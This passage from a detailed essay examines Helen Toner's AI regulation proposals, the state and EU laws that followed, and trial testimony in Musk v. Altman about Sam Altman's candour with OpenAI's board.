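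The sitting directors did not explain in their reply how the board could dismiss Altman if it ever needed to. OpenAI still depended on Microsoft's computers and on employees who could find work elsewhere within days. Fortune described Taylor and Summers as more "investor-friendly" than the directors they replaced, which may have made a confrontation with investors less likely without making the board more likely to win one. Nobody could know in May 2024 whether the new board would withstand pressure, because it had not yet publicly opposed Altman on anything important.

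Their assurance about Altman also depended on who gave it. Metz (2025) reports in *Larry Summers steps down from OpenAI board over Epstein ties* that Summers resigned from OpenAI's board in November 2025, after US lawmakers released his correspondence with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. His departure had nothing to do with Altman's candour or AI safety, but it left the board with only one of the two directors who had vouched for Altman from near-daily contact.

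## The regulation they asked for, April 2024 to 2025

All four directors said they wanted effective regulation, but the former directors said far more about what it should contain, and most of that detail comes from Toner. She and McCauley asked for transparency requirements and incident tracking in their Economist essay, but McCauley is not named on the talks, testimony and articles in which Toner explained how such rules might work. Licensed auditors, whistleblower rules and "adaptation buffers" are therefore Toner's proposals, and McCauley may not agree with all of them.

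### The TED talk

Toner presented an early version of her list at the TED conference in Vancouver on 16 April 2024, almost six weeks before the essay. She started from the fact that nobody fully understands AI, including the people who build it. The Wright brothers didn't know how to build a plane, she said in *How to Govern AI* (2024), but everyone knew what it meant to fly, whereas AI researchers don't agree on what intelligence is. A neural network, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, can contain trillions of numbers, and researchers don't yet have a good way to work out what all the numbers do.

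This makes ordinary safety standards hard to write. Toner's proposals would give outsiders more information before anyone tried.

Toner wanted companies to be required to tell the public what they were building, what it could do and "how they're managing risks", according to Bloomberg's *Former OpenAI Board Member Calls for Audits of Top AI Companies* (2024). She wanted outside "AI auditors" to scrutinise their work, so that the companies were not the only ones checking their own claims. She also suggested a system for reporting incidents, such as an AI-enabled cyberattack. OODA Loop reports that she compared it to collecting data after plane crashes.

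With the disclosures and audits, OpenAI's directors could have compared what Altman told them with a published, audited account of the company's safety work. But if the law had required OpenAI to publish only on the day of a release, the directors would have learned about ChatGPT no sooner than they did from Twitter.

### Existing agencies and a duty to report

On The TED AI Show, Toner said that many uses of AI needed no new rules, and that she was happy for Spotify to choose her songs however it liked. Where AI could do real damage, existing law often applied. Lenders may not discriminate by race, whether a person or a program makes the decision, and the Department of Transportation was already dealing with self-driving cars. She thought existing agencies might need more staff or small changes to their powers. A year earlier, in an interview that PYMNTS later cited, she had called it an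 open question whether to rely on existing regulators or a central AI agency.

She expected people to get used to scams that imitate a relative's voice, as they had with earlier online scams. She was stricter about private companies using facial recognition, after the owner of Madison Square Garden used it to keep out lawyers involved in lawsuits against the company. Sidhu said afterwards that he had expected her to think the more laws the better, but that she wasn't like that at all.

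Toner favoured a reporting requirement for the most advanced systems. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required companies training especially powerful models to give the government certain information about them. Companies did not need government approval for these models, and the government could not use the requirement to stop them from building one.

The order would have done little for OpenAI's board even if Biden had signed it years earlier. As Toner explained in *Governance for Advanced General-Purpose AI* (2024), a talk to AI researchers that July, the order applied to models trained with more than 10^26 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of that threshold. The European Union's AI Act set its threshold at 10^25, low enough to include GPT-4 but not the much smaller model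 behind ChatGPT.

Toner also wanted public money for the science of measuring AI, because researchers struggled to say how capable a system was or which of two systems was "smarter". Better measurement would help directors as well as regulators. Even if a chief executive reports a safety test honestly, the board can't judge the result if nobody knows what a good one looks like.

### The Senate testimony

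Toner gave her fullest list of proposed measures to a subcommittee of the Senate Judiciary Committee on 17 September 2024. Three weeks earlier, she and her colleague Zachary Arnold had tried to find policies that two feuding camps could both support. In *AI Regulation's Champions Can Seize Common Ground—or Be Swept Aside*, Arnold and Toner (2024) called these camps the "doomers", who fear that AI could escape human control, and the "ethicists", who worry more about the harm it already does. They chose measures that were useful against both dangers, and most of these reappeared in *Written testimony of Helen Toner* (2024).

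| Proposal | How it would work | Related problem at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency requirements | Developers disclose their training data, tests, risk management, internal use of models and incidents | The directors depended on Altman's account |
| Research on measurement and safety | Federal agencies pay for better ways to test AI | The directors could not tell how well safety processes worked |
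| Outside audits | Auditors licensed by a federal authority check companies' claims against confidential records | Nobody independent checked what the directors heard |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees take safety concerns to officials through a clear legal channel | Executives spoke up late, and some staff feared retaliation |
| Technical staff in government | Agencies hire people who can understand what companies report | None directly |
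| Clearer liability | Developers and deployers know when they must pay for harm | Commercial pressure rewarded speed |

Toner called these measures "light-touch", and they are much more modest than the headline *AI firms mustn't govern themselves* suggests. If Congress had passed all six, OpenAI would still have decided for itself whether to release a model. The government would have known more about the decision, and injured people might have found it easier to sue.

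David Evan Harris, a former Meta employee who also testified at the hearing, supported a framework by the subcommittee's leaders, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, that would require companies to obtain a licence for high-risk AI development. Toner praised the senators' work on the framework, but her own six proposals would license only the auditors.

Toner did want Congress to prepare stronger oversight to introduce as AI advanced. She pointed to "if-then commitments", under which a company agrees in advance to take certain precautions if its model shows a particular dangerous ability. These were voluntary at the time. Starting with information makes sense when experts disagree about the danger, but the plan depends on lawmakers acting quickly once they learn something alarming. Toner had told the researchers in July that Congress was dysfunctional, and quoted a friend who thought the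 House was in its worst state since the Civil War.

Most of Toner's six proposals would make it harder to mislead people. Only liability would directly change financial incentives, by making carelessness more expensive, and she said little about how it should work beyond calling for clarity. None of the six would have kept OpenAI's employees from threatening to leave for Microsoft.

### An unapproved launch in India

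In her written testimony, Toner said she had learned at OpenAI "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line". When Blumenthal asked what she had in mind, Toner gave two examples that she said were already public (Hendrix, *Transcript*, 2024).

The first was the deployment safety board, which OpenAI and Microsoft had set up to coordinate safety when Microsoft used OpenAI's models. In the board's early days, Microsoft gave GPT-4 to tens of thousands of users in India without its approval. Her other example was GPT-4o, which OpenAI launched in May 2024, the day before a Google event that might have overshadowed it. People inside OpenAI had complained that they could not fully carry out the company's safety commitments in time.

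Here Toner used specific incidents to connect commercial pressure with safety, which her essay with McCauley had not done. The examples are limited as evidence about Altman, because Microsoft went ahead without approval in India and Toner had left OpenAI by the time it launched GPT-4o.

Hawley then asked Toner about her claim that Altman had given the directors inaccurate information about safety processes. Toner said the deployment safety board was one process she had in mind, but she did not say what Altman had told the directors about it. As a hypothetical example, a chief executive would have given them inaccurate information if he had assured them that every launch went through the safety board and the launch in India had not.

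A general duty to describe safety processes would probably not have exposed this. OpenAI could have truthfully reported that it had a joint safety board to review launches. Hawley read out a similar statement that Altman had made to senators in 2023, that OpenAI tested every new system extensively and brought in outside experts before releasing it, and asked whether it was accurate. Toner replied that the company's activities could be accurately described that way, and that the real questions were how much testing was enough, who decided and what incentives they had. The company could say that a safety team had reviewed a product whether the team had helped design it from the beginning or received it a couple of weeks before the launch.

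A more specific duty would work better. The law could require the company to state, for each launch, when the safety board approved it and when the first customers got access. To hide the launch in India, someone would then have to leave it out or enter a false date, and lying to a government agency is riskier than falsely reassuring a director. The law would need to define "launch" carefully, because a company might argue that a trial its business partner ran in one country didn't count.

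An outside auditor would have had the best chance of catching the skipped review. She could have compared the dates of the safety board's approvals with Microsoft's records of when users in India first got access to GPT-4. OpenAI's records alone might have shown nothing wrong. She would also have had to check enough launches. If one of 20 launches had skipped the review, checking five at random would have given her only a 25% chance of finding it. AI companies release few enough major models that an auditor could check them all.

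The audit would come too late for the users in India, but the directors could use it to check what they had heard, provided the auditor reported to them as well as to the government. They would also have a written finding to show others. In November 2023 the employees wanted specific facts, and an independent finding that management had misdescribed a safety review would have been harder to dismiss than the word of four directors. But an auditor of safety processes could not have settled what Altman told his colleagues about McCauley's opinion of Toner.

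### Whistleblowers and safety plans

Employees often know about a skipped review long before an auditor does. William Saunders, a former OpenAI researcher who testified alongside Toner, told the senators that these employees need to know whom to contact and need protection even when the company has broken no law. Toner said existing protections were weak because they mostly covered reports of illegal conduct, and very little of what worried AI employees was illegal. An employee had to guess, for example, whether a safety problem was enough of a financial matter for the Securities and Exchange Commission to protect her.

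In her 2025 interview with Cognitive Revolution, Toner proposed a way around this. A company would write a safety and security plan and either publish it or give it to the government. Employees could then report the company if it didn't follow the plan. That gives them a much clearer test than whether they feel worried enough to call a hotline, and it's fairer to the company, which has legitimate secrets to protect. In the example from India, the plan would say that every launch needs the safety board's approval, and an employee who saw a launch go ahead without it could report a definite breach.

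Toner wanted the company to explain its own methods, rather than have officials prescribe what the plan must contain. The company would also disclose test results and how it intended its models to behave. A company could therefore write a weak plan and follow it perfectly, but disclosure would at least let competitors, researchers and journalists see that it was weak.

This kind of protection would have covered only part of what OpenAI's executives eventually told the directors in October 2023. A false statement about a safety review might breach a plan, but a toxic atmosphere and what the executives called psychological abuse would not. The executives also didn't need a new law to complain to the directors.

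Toner told Cognitive Revolution that employees at AI companies were in a very powerful position. She warned that they might have less power later because they were building systems that could replace them. Those who were waiting for an obvious crisis before speaking up might therefore never do so.

### Adaptation buffers

Toner opposes some of the strictest controls proposed by other people worried about AI. In 2025, some of them wanted to stop dangerous models from spreading, as governments try to do with nuclear weapons. They feared that a terrorist could use such a model to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. Toner took the danger seriously, but in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* she argued that a lasting ban on access would be ineffective and a threat to freedom.

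Her argument depends on two trends. The best model in the world costs more to build each year, while the cost of matching any given level of ability falls quickly. If the first model that can help a novice hack a power grid costs $100 million to build, and that cost falls by two-thirds a year, building an equally capable model would cost about $1.2 million after four years and about $140,000 after six. A government could at first control the technology by watching a few large data centres, but eventually it would have to watch a huge number of ordinary computers.

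She compared this to a world in which making a nuclear bomb took less and less uranium. Inspectors would end up searching farms, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. An essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute similarly argues that nuclear controls have been enormously expensive and have worked to some extent only because weapons need enriched uranium, which is hard to get.

Toner proposed instead using what she called the adaptation buffer, the time between when a leading company shows that AI can do something dangerous and when almost anyone can get a model that does it. In that time, governments could stockpile protective equipment, screen orders for synthetic DNA, expand vaccine production or help power and water companies improve their security. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) had already urged governments to reduce the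 harm from AI that was going to spread anyway.

This is another reason for the disclosures Toner wanted, though it is unrelated to how OpenAI's board failed. Nobody outside a company can start preparing until they know what its newest model can do. Better forecasts of dangerous abilities would give outsiders more time to prepare. Toner also supported short delays before companies release models for anyone to download, which would have the same effect.

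The buffer may be very short, which weakens the idea. Toner said the Chinese company DeepSeek had matched American reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, within a month or two, or six to nine months if the underlying model is counted. Water companies take longer than that to replace their computer systems, and she accepted that adaptation might not be enough if AI advanced very quickly. She also limited the argument to misuse by people, and was much less confident that society could adapt to AI systems that escaped human control.

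She was sceptical of pausing AI development for a fixed number of months, even to address that danger. She preferred conditions, such as forbidding a company to go further until it understood its system well enough. She told Cognitive Revolution that she had seen no complete set of rules she liked for the most advanced AI, and that her own "building blocks" might be far from enough if time was short.

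### The laws that followed

Shortly before Toner testified, California's legislature passed a much stronger bill than anything she proposed. SB 1047 would have applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Their developers would have had to write a safety protocol, be able to shut the model down, hire an outside auditor every year and report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours. The attorney general could have sued a developer whose failure to comply led to serious harm. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, 12 days after Toner's hearing, objecting that it singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings.

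OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 in August, arguing that Congress, not a state, should regulate such models. Congress had no comparable bill close to passing, though the position was a respectable one. Three months earlier, Taylor and Summers had written that OpenAI supported effective regulation. At the hearing, Blumenthal complained that technology companies always say they favour regulation, "just not that regulation".

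A year later, Newsom signed a narrower law, SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. The largest developers must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They must publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who work on these risks and report a serious danger or a violation.

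SB 53 is very close to what Toner described to Cognitive Revolution. The company writes its own plan, it may not make materially false statements about whether it follows the plan, and some of its employees can safely report that it doesn't. If SB 53 had applied to OpenAI in 2023, it probably would not have covered a private remark from Altman to a director. But the directors could have compared the remark with a public document that the company could be fined for falsifying. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, which is very little for a company of OpenAI's size.

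New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53. It is due to take effect in January 2027. The act gives companies 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an office within the state's financial regulator to oversee the companies.

The European Union went further. Since August 2025, companies whose general-purpose models were trained with more than 10^25 operations have had to notify the European Commission, test the models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. A year later, the Commission gained the power to fine companies that break these rules. It can also demand documents and evaluate a model itself, so it doesn't have to rely on what a company chooses to publish.

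Neither California's SB 53 nor New York's RAISE Act requires an outside audit, the proposal that would have helped OpenAI's directors most. In January 2026, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, founded an institute to promote independent audits of the leading AI companies, as Fortune (2026) reported. In August, Fortune (2026) published an argument for the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in Congress that would establish licensed "Independent Verification Organizations", which closely resemble the licensed auditors in Toner's testimony.

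### Cost, expertise and capture

The usual objection to such rules is that they slow companies down. Toner told the senators that her measures "would in no way impede further innovation", which is too strong, because audits and reports take staff time away from other work. She argued more convincingly that some rules encourage useful inventions. Banks developed better security, she said, when they had to cover the cost of credit card fraud. She also thought people would use AI more if rules led them to trust it, as safety standards lead them to trust food.

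Companies often add that regulation would let China win. Toner answered that China regulated its own AI industry quite heavily, was struggling to get advanced chips and was far from overtaking the United States. Four months later, DeepSeek released a model that made the American lead look much smaller. That weakened part of her answer, but a duty to publish test results would do little to shrink a company's lead, whether large or small.

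Senator Dick Durbin asked how officials could regulate an industry they did not understand. Margaret Mitchell, a former Google researcher, thought the government could hire experts but noted that technology companies were offering some of them million-dollar packages. Toner said people focused too much on pay. She knew several people who wanted to work for the government but found the hiring process impossible. Others she knew had been hired and had to use very old computers. Licensed auditors would help, since private firms can pay more than agencies.

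Regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they were meant to restrain, is harder to answer. Toner pointed out on the podcast that one Senate aide might cover technology, trade, veterans, agriculture and education, and so has to rely on outside experts. She thought companies needed a place in the discussion because policymakers who did not understand the technology could make bad mistakes, but that independent groups needed enough money to challenge the companies. As an example of what could happen otherwise, Harris said lobbyists in California had persuaded legislators at the last minute to change "shall" to "may", which turned requirements into suggestions.

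Tech Policy Press warned in 2025 that a weak federal standard written by the industry could override state laws, make companies look responsible and let them carry on as before. Toner's transparency requirements could have the same effect if Congress passed them instead of stronger rules. She meant them as a first step towards stronger rules, but they would not oblige Congress to go further.

Auditors can be captured too, because an auditor has a reason to be lenient if the AI company chooses and pays it. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen, for example, approved Enron's accounts for years before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The federal authority that Toner proposed could withdraw a lenient auditor's licence, but only if its staff knew enough about AI to recognise a bad audit.

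## Testimony under oath and new documents, 2025 to May 2026

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI and gave it $38 million, sued the company, Altman and Brockman in 2024, accusing them of abandoning its charitable mission to enrich insiders. The suit was not over Altman's firing, but Musk's lawyers told the jury in Oakland that even OpenAI's board had not trusted Altman, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* reports. They also presented Microsoft's part in Altman's return as evidence that he no longer served the charity.

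Unlike WilmerHale, Musk's lawyers could compel people to testify and hand over documents, and witnesses who lied risked prosecution for perjury. But the evidence has limits, because many witnesses appeared only in recorded depositions, which the court partly unsealed, and the lawyers asking the questions worked for business rivals.

### Sutskever's memo

Sutskever gave his deposition on 1 October 2025. According to the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors that accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying", undermining his executives and pitting them against one another. The directors had asked him for supporting screenshots after he discussed his concerns with them. He thought the directors should fire Altman. He sent the memo only to D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner, by disappearing email, because he believed Altman would stop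 the discussions if he learned of them.

This confirms that the documents Toner described in 2024 existed. It also makes it hard to accept the earlier denial by Sutskever's lawyer, who called it "categorically false" that Sutskever had approached the board. Toner testified that the process began when Sutskever contacted her, according to courtroom notes by Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026).

Sutskever had made up his mind well before he wrote the memo, so it is closer to a case against Altman than to an inquiry. He had considered replacing Altman for at least a year and was waiting until most of the directors were "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures of Hoffman, Zilis and Hurd in 2023 gave him that opportunity.

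Questioned by OpenAI's lawyer, Sarah Eddy, Sutskever admitted that he had checked little of his memo. Most or all of the screenshots came from Murati. The memo stated that Y Combinator had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour, which Murati had heard from Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer. Sutskever never asked Lightcap about it. He also repeated Murati's claim that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman, without asking Brockman. When Eddy asked why he hadn't spoken to the people named in the memo, he said it hadn't occurred to him. The memo suggested colleagues for the directors to interview, but he did not know whether the directors had interviewed them.

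The two executives who complained to the board were therefore much less independent of each other than they seemed. If five separate incidents would raise a director's estimate of the chance that a chief executive is dishonest from 10% to 78%, five stories that all depend on one person's reliability might raise it only to about 18%. The real figure should be higher than 18%, because screenshots of Altman's own messages don't depend entirely on Murati's word. Still, a careful board would have wanted to hear from someone else.

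The directors had an obvious reason not to check the evidence with other executives. They wanted to keep their discussions secret, and asking half a dozen executives whether the chief executive was a liar would probably have alerted him within a day. A regulator or outside auditor who questions executives every year has less of this problem, because routine questions don't reveal a new suspicion.

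Sutskever, one of the four people who voted for the firing, said the process was rushed because the board was "inexperienced" in board matters. This matches WilmerHale's criticism.

He also said he had thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for Toner to publish her paper while she was a director, and that at one point he supported removing her. If Altman, Brockman and Sutskever had all voted to remove her, they would have needed only one more vote, from D'Angelo or McCauley. What Altman told people about McCauley's opinion could therefore have decided whether Toner stayed on the board.

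Sutskever also said that on the weekend after the firing, the directors discussed a merger in which Anthropic would have taken over OpenAI's leadership. The former directors had not mentioned this in 2024. Sutskever did not know who had approached whom. He was very unhappy about the idea and recalled that Toner was the most supportive director. The talks ended quickly because of practical obstacles. A merger might have served OpenAI's mission, but it would have replaced one commercial AI company's management with another's. The talks also suggest that the directors had no settled plan for what would follow the firing.

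### Murati's complaints and her change of side

Jurors watched Murati's deposition on 6 May 2026. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's legal department had decided that a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need to go before the deployment safety board OpenAI shared with Microsoft. Asked whether Altman was telling the truth, she answered "no" (Peters, 2026, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*). The lawyer whose opinion Altman had allegedly misreported was Jason Kwon.

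This was the most specific sworn accusation of a lie about safety, but the alleged lie was to an executive, not to the directors. TokenFeed reports that Murati checked with Kwon and then made sure the model went through the safety board anyway. If so, the review was not skipped. Musk's lawyer nevertheless asked an expert witness to assume that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. Sutskever, whose memo had a section on the incident, admitted that he didn't know whether the model had gone through the safety board or whether Altman had wanted it to.

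The expert was David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School whom Musk's side paid $1,500 an hour. He said a nonprofit board could not accept such conduct from its chief executive even if the model proved safe, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That seems right, since a board that tolerates a false report because no harm followed has no reason to expect the next one to be true.

Murati also testified that by autumn 2023 Altman was "not always" candid with her, that he had undermined her as chief technology officer and that he had set executives against one another, Harrison Dupré reports. She still wanted him back, and had pressed the directors for a fuller justification of the firing. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) quotes her as saying that OpenAI was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart". She said the directors had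 not followed a process that could be trusted or been transparent about the firing.

Toner blamed Murati in turn. *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026) reports Toner's testimony that Murati wanted the directors to make the decision look legitimate before she would serve as interim chief executive. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which way the wind would blow and "didn't realize that she was the wind". Toner thought Murati could have made the decision look legitimate herself by telling her team that her conversations with the directors had been a significant factor in it.

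Their text messages and documents help with this dispute. Early on Monday 20 November, Murati wrote to Altman that the directors had walked her through "all the reasons" why he could not be chief executive. So at least one senior leader had heard the directors' case in some detail, and much of it had come from her. Her signature came first on the letter in which employees complained that the directors had given no specifics. She had also told Altman that she was "hoping Satya can help undo this".

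Both women have a point. A board that relies on an executive's complaints should find out before the firing whether she will repeat them to the staff, and have a plan if she won't. But Murati's silence deprived the employees of the one explanation they might have believed, since she was their boss and most of them didn't know the directors.

### What Toner and McCauley added

In video testimony reported by Fortune (2026), Toner said there was "no one single cause" for the firing and attributed it to a pattern of behavior involving Altman's honesty and his resistance to oversight. She had said much the same in 2024, but she described new incidents in her deposition. Heath (2026) published extracts from the deposition in *‘Sideshow’ concerns and billionaire dreams* after the court unsealed thousands of pages of evidence.

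Some of the most useful extracts concern the board's membership. In 2023 the directors considered adding an AI safety expert, and their candidates included the researchers Paul Christiano and Dan Hendrycks. Toner said that Altman dragged his feet, contributed significantly to a deadlock and generally proposed people from commercial start-ups. The board was short of members in November 2023 partly because its members could not agree, and by her account Altman was one reason they could not. Wanting directors with business experience was not improper, and many critics later said the board needed some.

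In April 2023 Altman emailed the board to suggest that D'Angelo step down because of a conflict of interest. D'Angelo's company ran Poe, a chatbot service that used models from OpenAI and its competitors. Toner said the directors had already agreed to disqualify someone only for close involvement with a company training its own rival models, which D'Angelo's company was not doing. Brockman then gave a different reason, that D'Angelo's dual role as customer and director was causing communication problems. Toner concluded that the two men were looking for an excuse to remove a director who had started supervising the company more actively. That is her interpretation of their motives, though the change of reason makes it more plausible.

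She also said Altman had proposed giving several hundred thousand dollars of his own money to Will Hurd's political campaign while expecting Hurd to rejoin the board. Altman dropped the idea after D'Angelo, McCauley and Toner objected. The directors' oversight worked in this case because Altman had told them about his plan. By contrast, they learned that he owned the Startup Fund only after other investors questioned D'Angelo about it at a dinner and D'Angelo emailed the board to ask how it was structured.

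McCauley's deposition is the best evidence of why the directors acted. Musk's lawyer listed six incidents, and she agreed that each had contributed:

- Altman's delay in adding a safety expert to the board, though her answer was about the failure of the whole process
- his statement that the safety board had approved three enhancements to GPT-4
- his failure to disclose the test of GPT-4 in India, which had gone ahead without the safety board's review
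- his failure to tell the directors about ChatGPT before its release
- his false claim that McCauley had said Toner should obviously leave the board
- his false claim about legal advice on GPT-4 Turbo, which the directors knew from screenshots

Three of the six concern safety reviews, so WilmerHale's finding that safety concerns did not cause the firing looks much less reassuring than Taylor and Summers suggested in 2024.

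McCauley mostly answered "yes" to descriptions that an opposing lawyer had written, and her answers are more direct evidence of what the directors believed than of what Altman did. The exception is the remark about Toner, because McCauley knows what she said, though she couldn't know firsthand what Altman told others about it.

She also told jurors about "repeated crisis events" caused by Altman's behaviour and a toxic culture in which other people copied his dishonesty. She said that after the firing, the directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees and telling them there had been an "evil coup".

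### Zilis on ChatGPT and Microsoft

Shivon Zilis was an OpenAI director when the company released ChatGPT and had left before the firing. She testified that the entire board had "voiced extreme concern" that something so large had happened without anyone telling the directors. Her testimony supports Toner's, which was calmer. Toner said she hadn't been surprised to learn of the launch from Twitter because she was used to the board not being very well informed. Together, their accounts undermine the defence that the launch was too minor for directors to care about, although the board might have become concerned only after ChatGPT became a sensation.

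Zilis is not a neutral witness, since she works for Musk's company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. Robertson and colleagues noted that her answers often differed slightly from those in her deposition, and Eddy mocked her for recovering "long-lost memories". These doubts matter more for her claim that the directors were all extremely concerned than for her testimony about ChatGPT, because OpenAI doesn't dispute that the directors were not told.

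She also said the firing had changed her opinion of OpenAI's deal with Microsoft. She recalled Nadella saying that Microsoft was "below them, above them, around them", which she understood as complete control and found terrifying. According to *Musk v. Altman live updates* (Wang, 2026), Nadella testified that he had not demanded Altman's return, but that Microsoft had wanted clarity from the board and had prepared to hire Altman and his colleagues if necessary. Altman pointed out that if OpenAI held back a technology for safety reasons, Microsoft could not sell it either. Both accounts of Microsoft's role can be true, because its job offer put enough pressure on the directors without any demand from Nadella.

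Zilis said her biggest worry was that, in her view, the law firm OpenAI hired had not told the public what really happened.

### The New Yorker investigation

Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz had raised a similar concern a month earlier, in their April 2026 New Yorker investigation of Altman. They reported that no written report from WilmerHale's inquiry had been released, although many employees and executives had expected one. Altman recalled that the directors who joined the board later had received oral briefings on the details, but a person involved in the matter disputed this. If that person is right, some of the directors responsible for supervising Altman had not heard the detailed findings about him.

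McCauley's deposition adds to the doubts about the review. She had worried that Taylor could not make disinterested decisions about Altman, who had proposed Taylor as a director before the firing. She also recalled, with heavy hedging, that Taylor had told D'Angelo in an interview for the board that he had known Altman for a long time and had many connections to him. Sutskever, whom the investigators interviewed, said that he had no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers, but that he was too far removed from the inquiry to judge its integrity.

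Oral findings are a poor basis for holding anyone to account. Later directors can't reread them, and two people who heard the same briefing may remember it differently, as this dispute shows. Musk's lawsuit may justify OpenAI's caution about putting the findings in writing, but without written findings the company can't prove that the review cleared Altman of any specific allegation.

Farrow and Marantz also drew on memos by Sutskever and by Dario Amodei, who had left OpenAI years earlier and now runs Anthropic. They described the contents as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). They said the material that Sutskever and others had compiled for the board ran to about 70 pages, not 52, a figure that may include his separate memo on Brockman. Amodei's memos are valuable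 because they can't have been based on Murati's 2023 complaints, though he now competes with Altman.

### Altman and Taylor in reply

Altman testified on 12 May that he "was not trying to deceive the Board" and felt bad about what he called misunderstandings, according to KTVU's *Live updates*. He accepted that there had been "a breakdown of trust" and a big difference of opinion. When Musk's lawyer asked whether he had misled people in business, he said he did not think so. He said he was not aware of McCauley's accusation of a toxic culture of lying "in those words".

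These answers deny bad intent without giving another version of each incident. That is a legitimate defence, since a false statement is a lie only if the speaker knows it is false. A busy chief executive could misremember a lawyer's advice, forget to mention a fund and assume that a colleague agrees with him, and honestly call the results misunderstandings. The defence is harder to accept in Altman's case because many people had such misunderstandings with him, and several of them had worked with him for years.

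DW reports that Taylor, who testified just before Altman, told the court about a formal takeover offer for OpenAI from a consortium led by Musk's company xAI. This supported OpenAI's argument that Musk's real aim was to control or damage a competitor, but it was unrelated to what Altman told the previous board.

OpenAI also called Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon professor. He said that in his experience the company had not put profit ahead of safety, and that about 200 people there worked on safety. He joined the board in August 2024, so he can speak about the new board's experience but not about 2023.

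### The allegations of 2024 after the trial

| Allegation | Sworn evidence for it | Evidence against it, or the reply | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altman did not tell the directors about ChatGPT | Toner, McCauley and Zilis confirmed it | OpenAI described a low-key research release of existing technology | Established, but not as deliberate concealment |
| He hid his ownership of the Startup Fund | Toner said the directors learned of it only after D'Angelo asked questions | OpenAI said he held it in name only and had no personal financial interest | Failure to disclose well supported; financial interest disputed |
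| He gave inaccurate information about safety processes | McCauley confirmed two incidents involving GPT-4; Murati said he misreported legal advice to her | Altman denied trying to deceive the board; GPT-4 Turbo may have been reviewed after all | Much stronger than in 2024 |
| He lied to directors to have Toner removed | McCauley confirmed that he had misreported her opinion | Altman spoke of misunderstandings; Sutskever had his own objections to Toner's paper | Fairly strong, though McCauley did not hear the remark herself |
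| Two executives complained of lying and psychological abuse | Sutskever confirmed his memo; Murati said Altman was not always truthful and undermined her | Murati called her concerns "completely management related"; most of the memo's material came from her | Complaints of dishonesty confirmed; abuse not established |
| Staff feared retaliation | Sutskever's memo alleged "subtle retaliation" against Murati | Sutskever had not spoken to the colleague who was present at the meetings | One unchecked case, which says little about the staff |
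| Y Combinator had fired him | Sutskever's memo repeated the story at third hand | Paul Graham said Altman had chosen OpenAI over Y Combinator | Still unproven |

The trial therefore strengthened Toner's account of Altman's honesty on the points that matter most to oversight. It also strengthened the criticism of the directors, who had a better case than the public knew in 2023 but had not tested it properly or prepared anyone else to defend it.

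### Profit and the loss of trust

The witnesses mostly agreed on the cause of the firing. McCauley, Toner and Sutskever all said they had stopped trusting Altman, and he accepted that trust had broken down. None of the six incidents McCauley confirmed was about money. Three weeks of trial had not connected the Economist essay's evidence of dishonesty to its conclusion about profit.

A few documents do connect the two. On 30 September 2022, Murati wrote in a list of complaints for Altman that OpenAI's most-cited goal was to earn $100 million in revenue, and that his position was that "it didn't matter how we got to this number". A filing by Musk's lawyers, which Heath quotes, says Microsoft had told Altman that OpenAI needed that much revenue to secure Microsoft's next $10 billion. The filing is advocacy, but Murati wrote her complaint long before anyone sued, and the matching number makes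 the filing's account more credible.

OpenAI released ChatGPT two months later without telling the directors. Pressure for revenue probably doesn't explain why Altman bypassed them, because the release was a low-key demo. Murati's document shows that commercial pressure reached the top of the company and caused what she called "chaos and churn", but not that it made Altman mislead anyone. Toner's account of the deadlock over new directors ties commercial interests more closely to Altman's dealings with the board, because a preference for commercial candidates over safety experts would directly affect how the board weighed profit against caution. But she described Altman's choices without giving his reasons for them.

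Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's preparations for AGI, testified that the company became less focused on research and more focused on commercial products while she was there. She also said that the directors who joined after Altman's return lacked their predecessors' safety experience. She did not link the company's commercial shift to Altman's dealings with the board.

The new evidence about how the firing was reversed is more revealing. Sutskever owned about $4 billion of vested shares in November 2023 and still voted to fire Altman, whom most investors wanted to keep. He testified that he hadn't been worried about losing his equity that weekend, and that he changed sides because he thought OpenAI would be destroyed. His actions support his claim about the equity, since someone mainly concerned about his shares would be unlikely to have started the process. Murati also said she feared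 that the company would collapse. Both had reasons to describe their motives favorably, and Sutskever still held a stake that he estimated at $7 billion in May 2026, but greed is a poor explanation for what either of them did.

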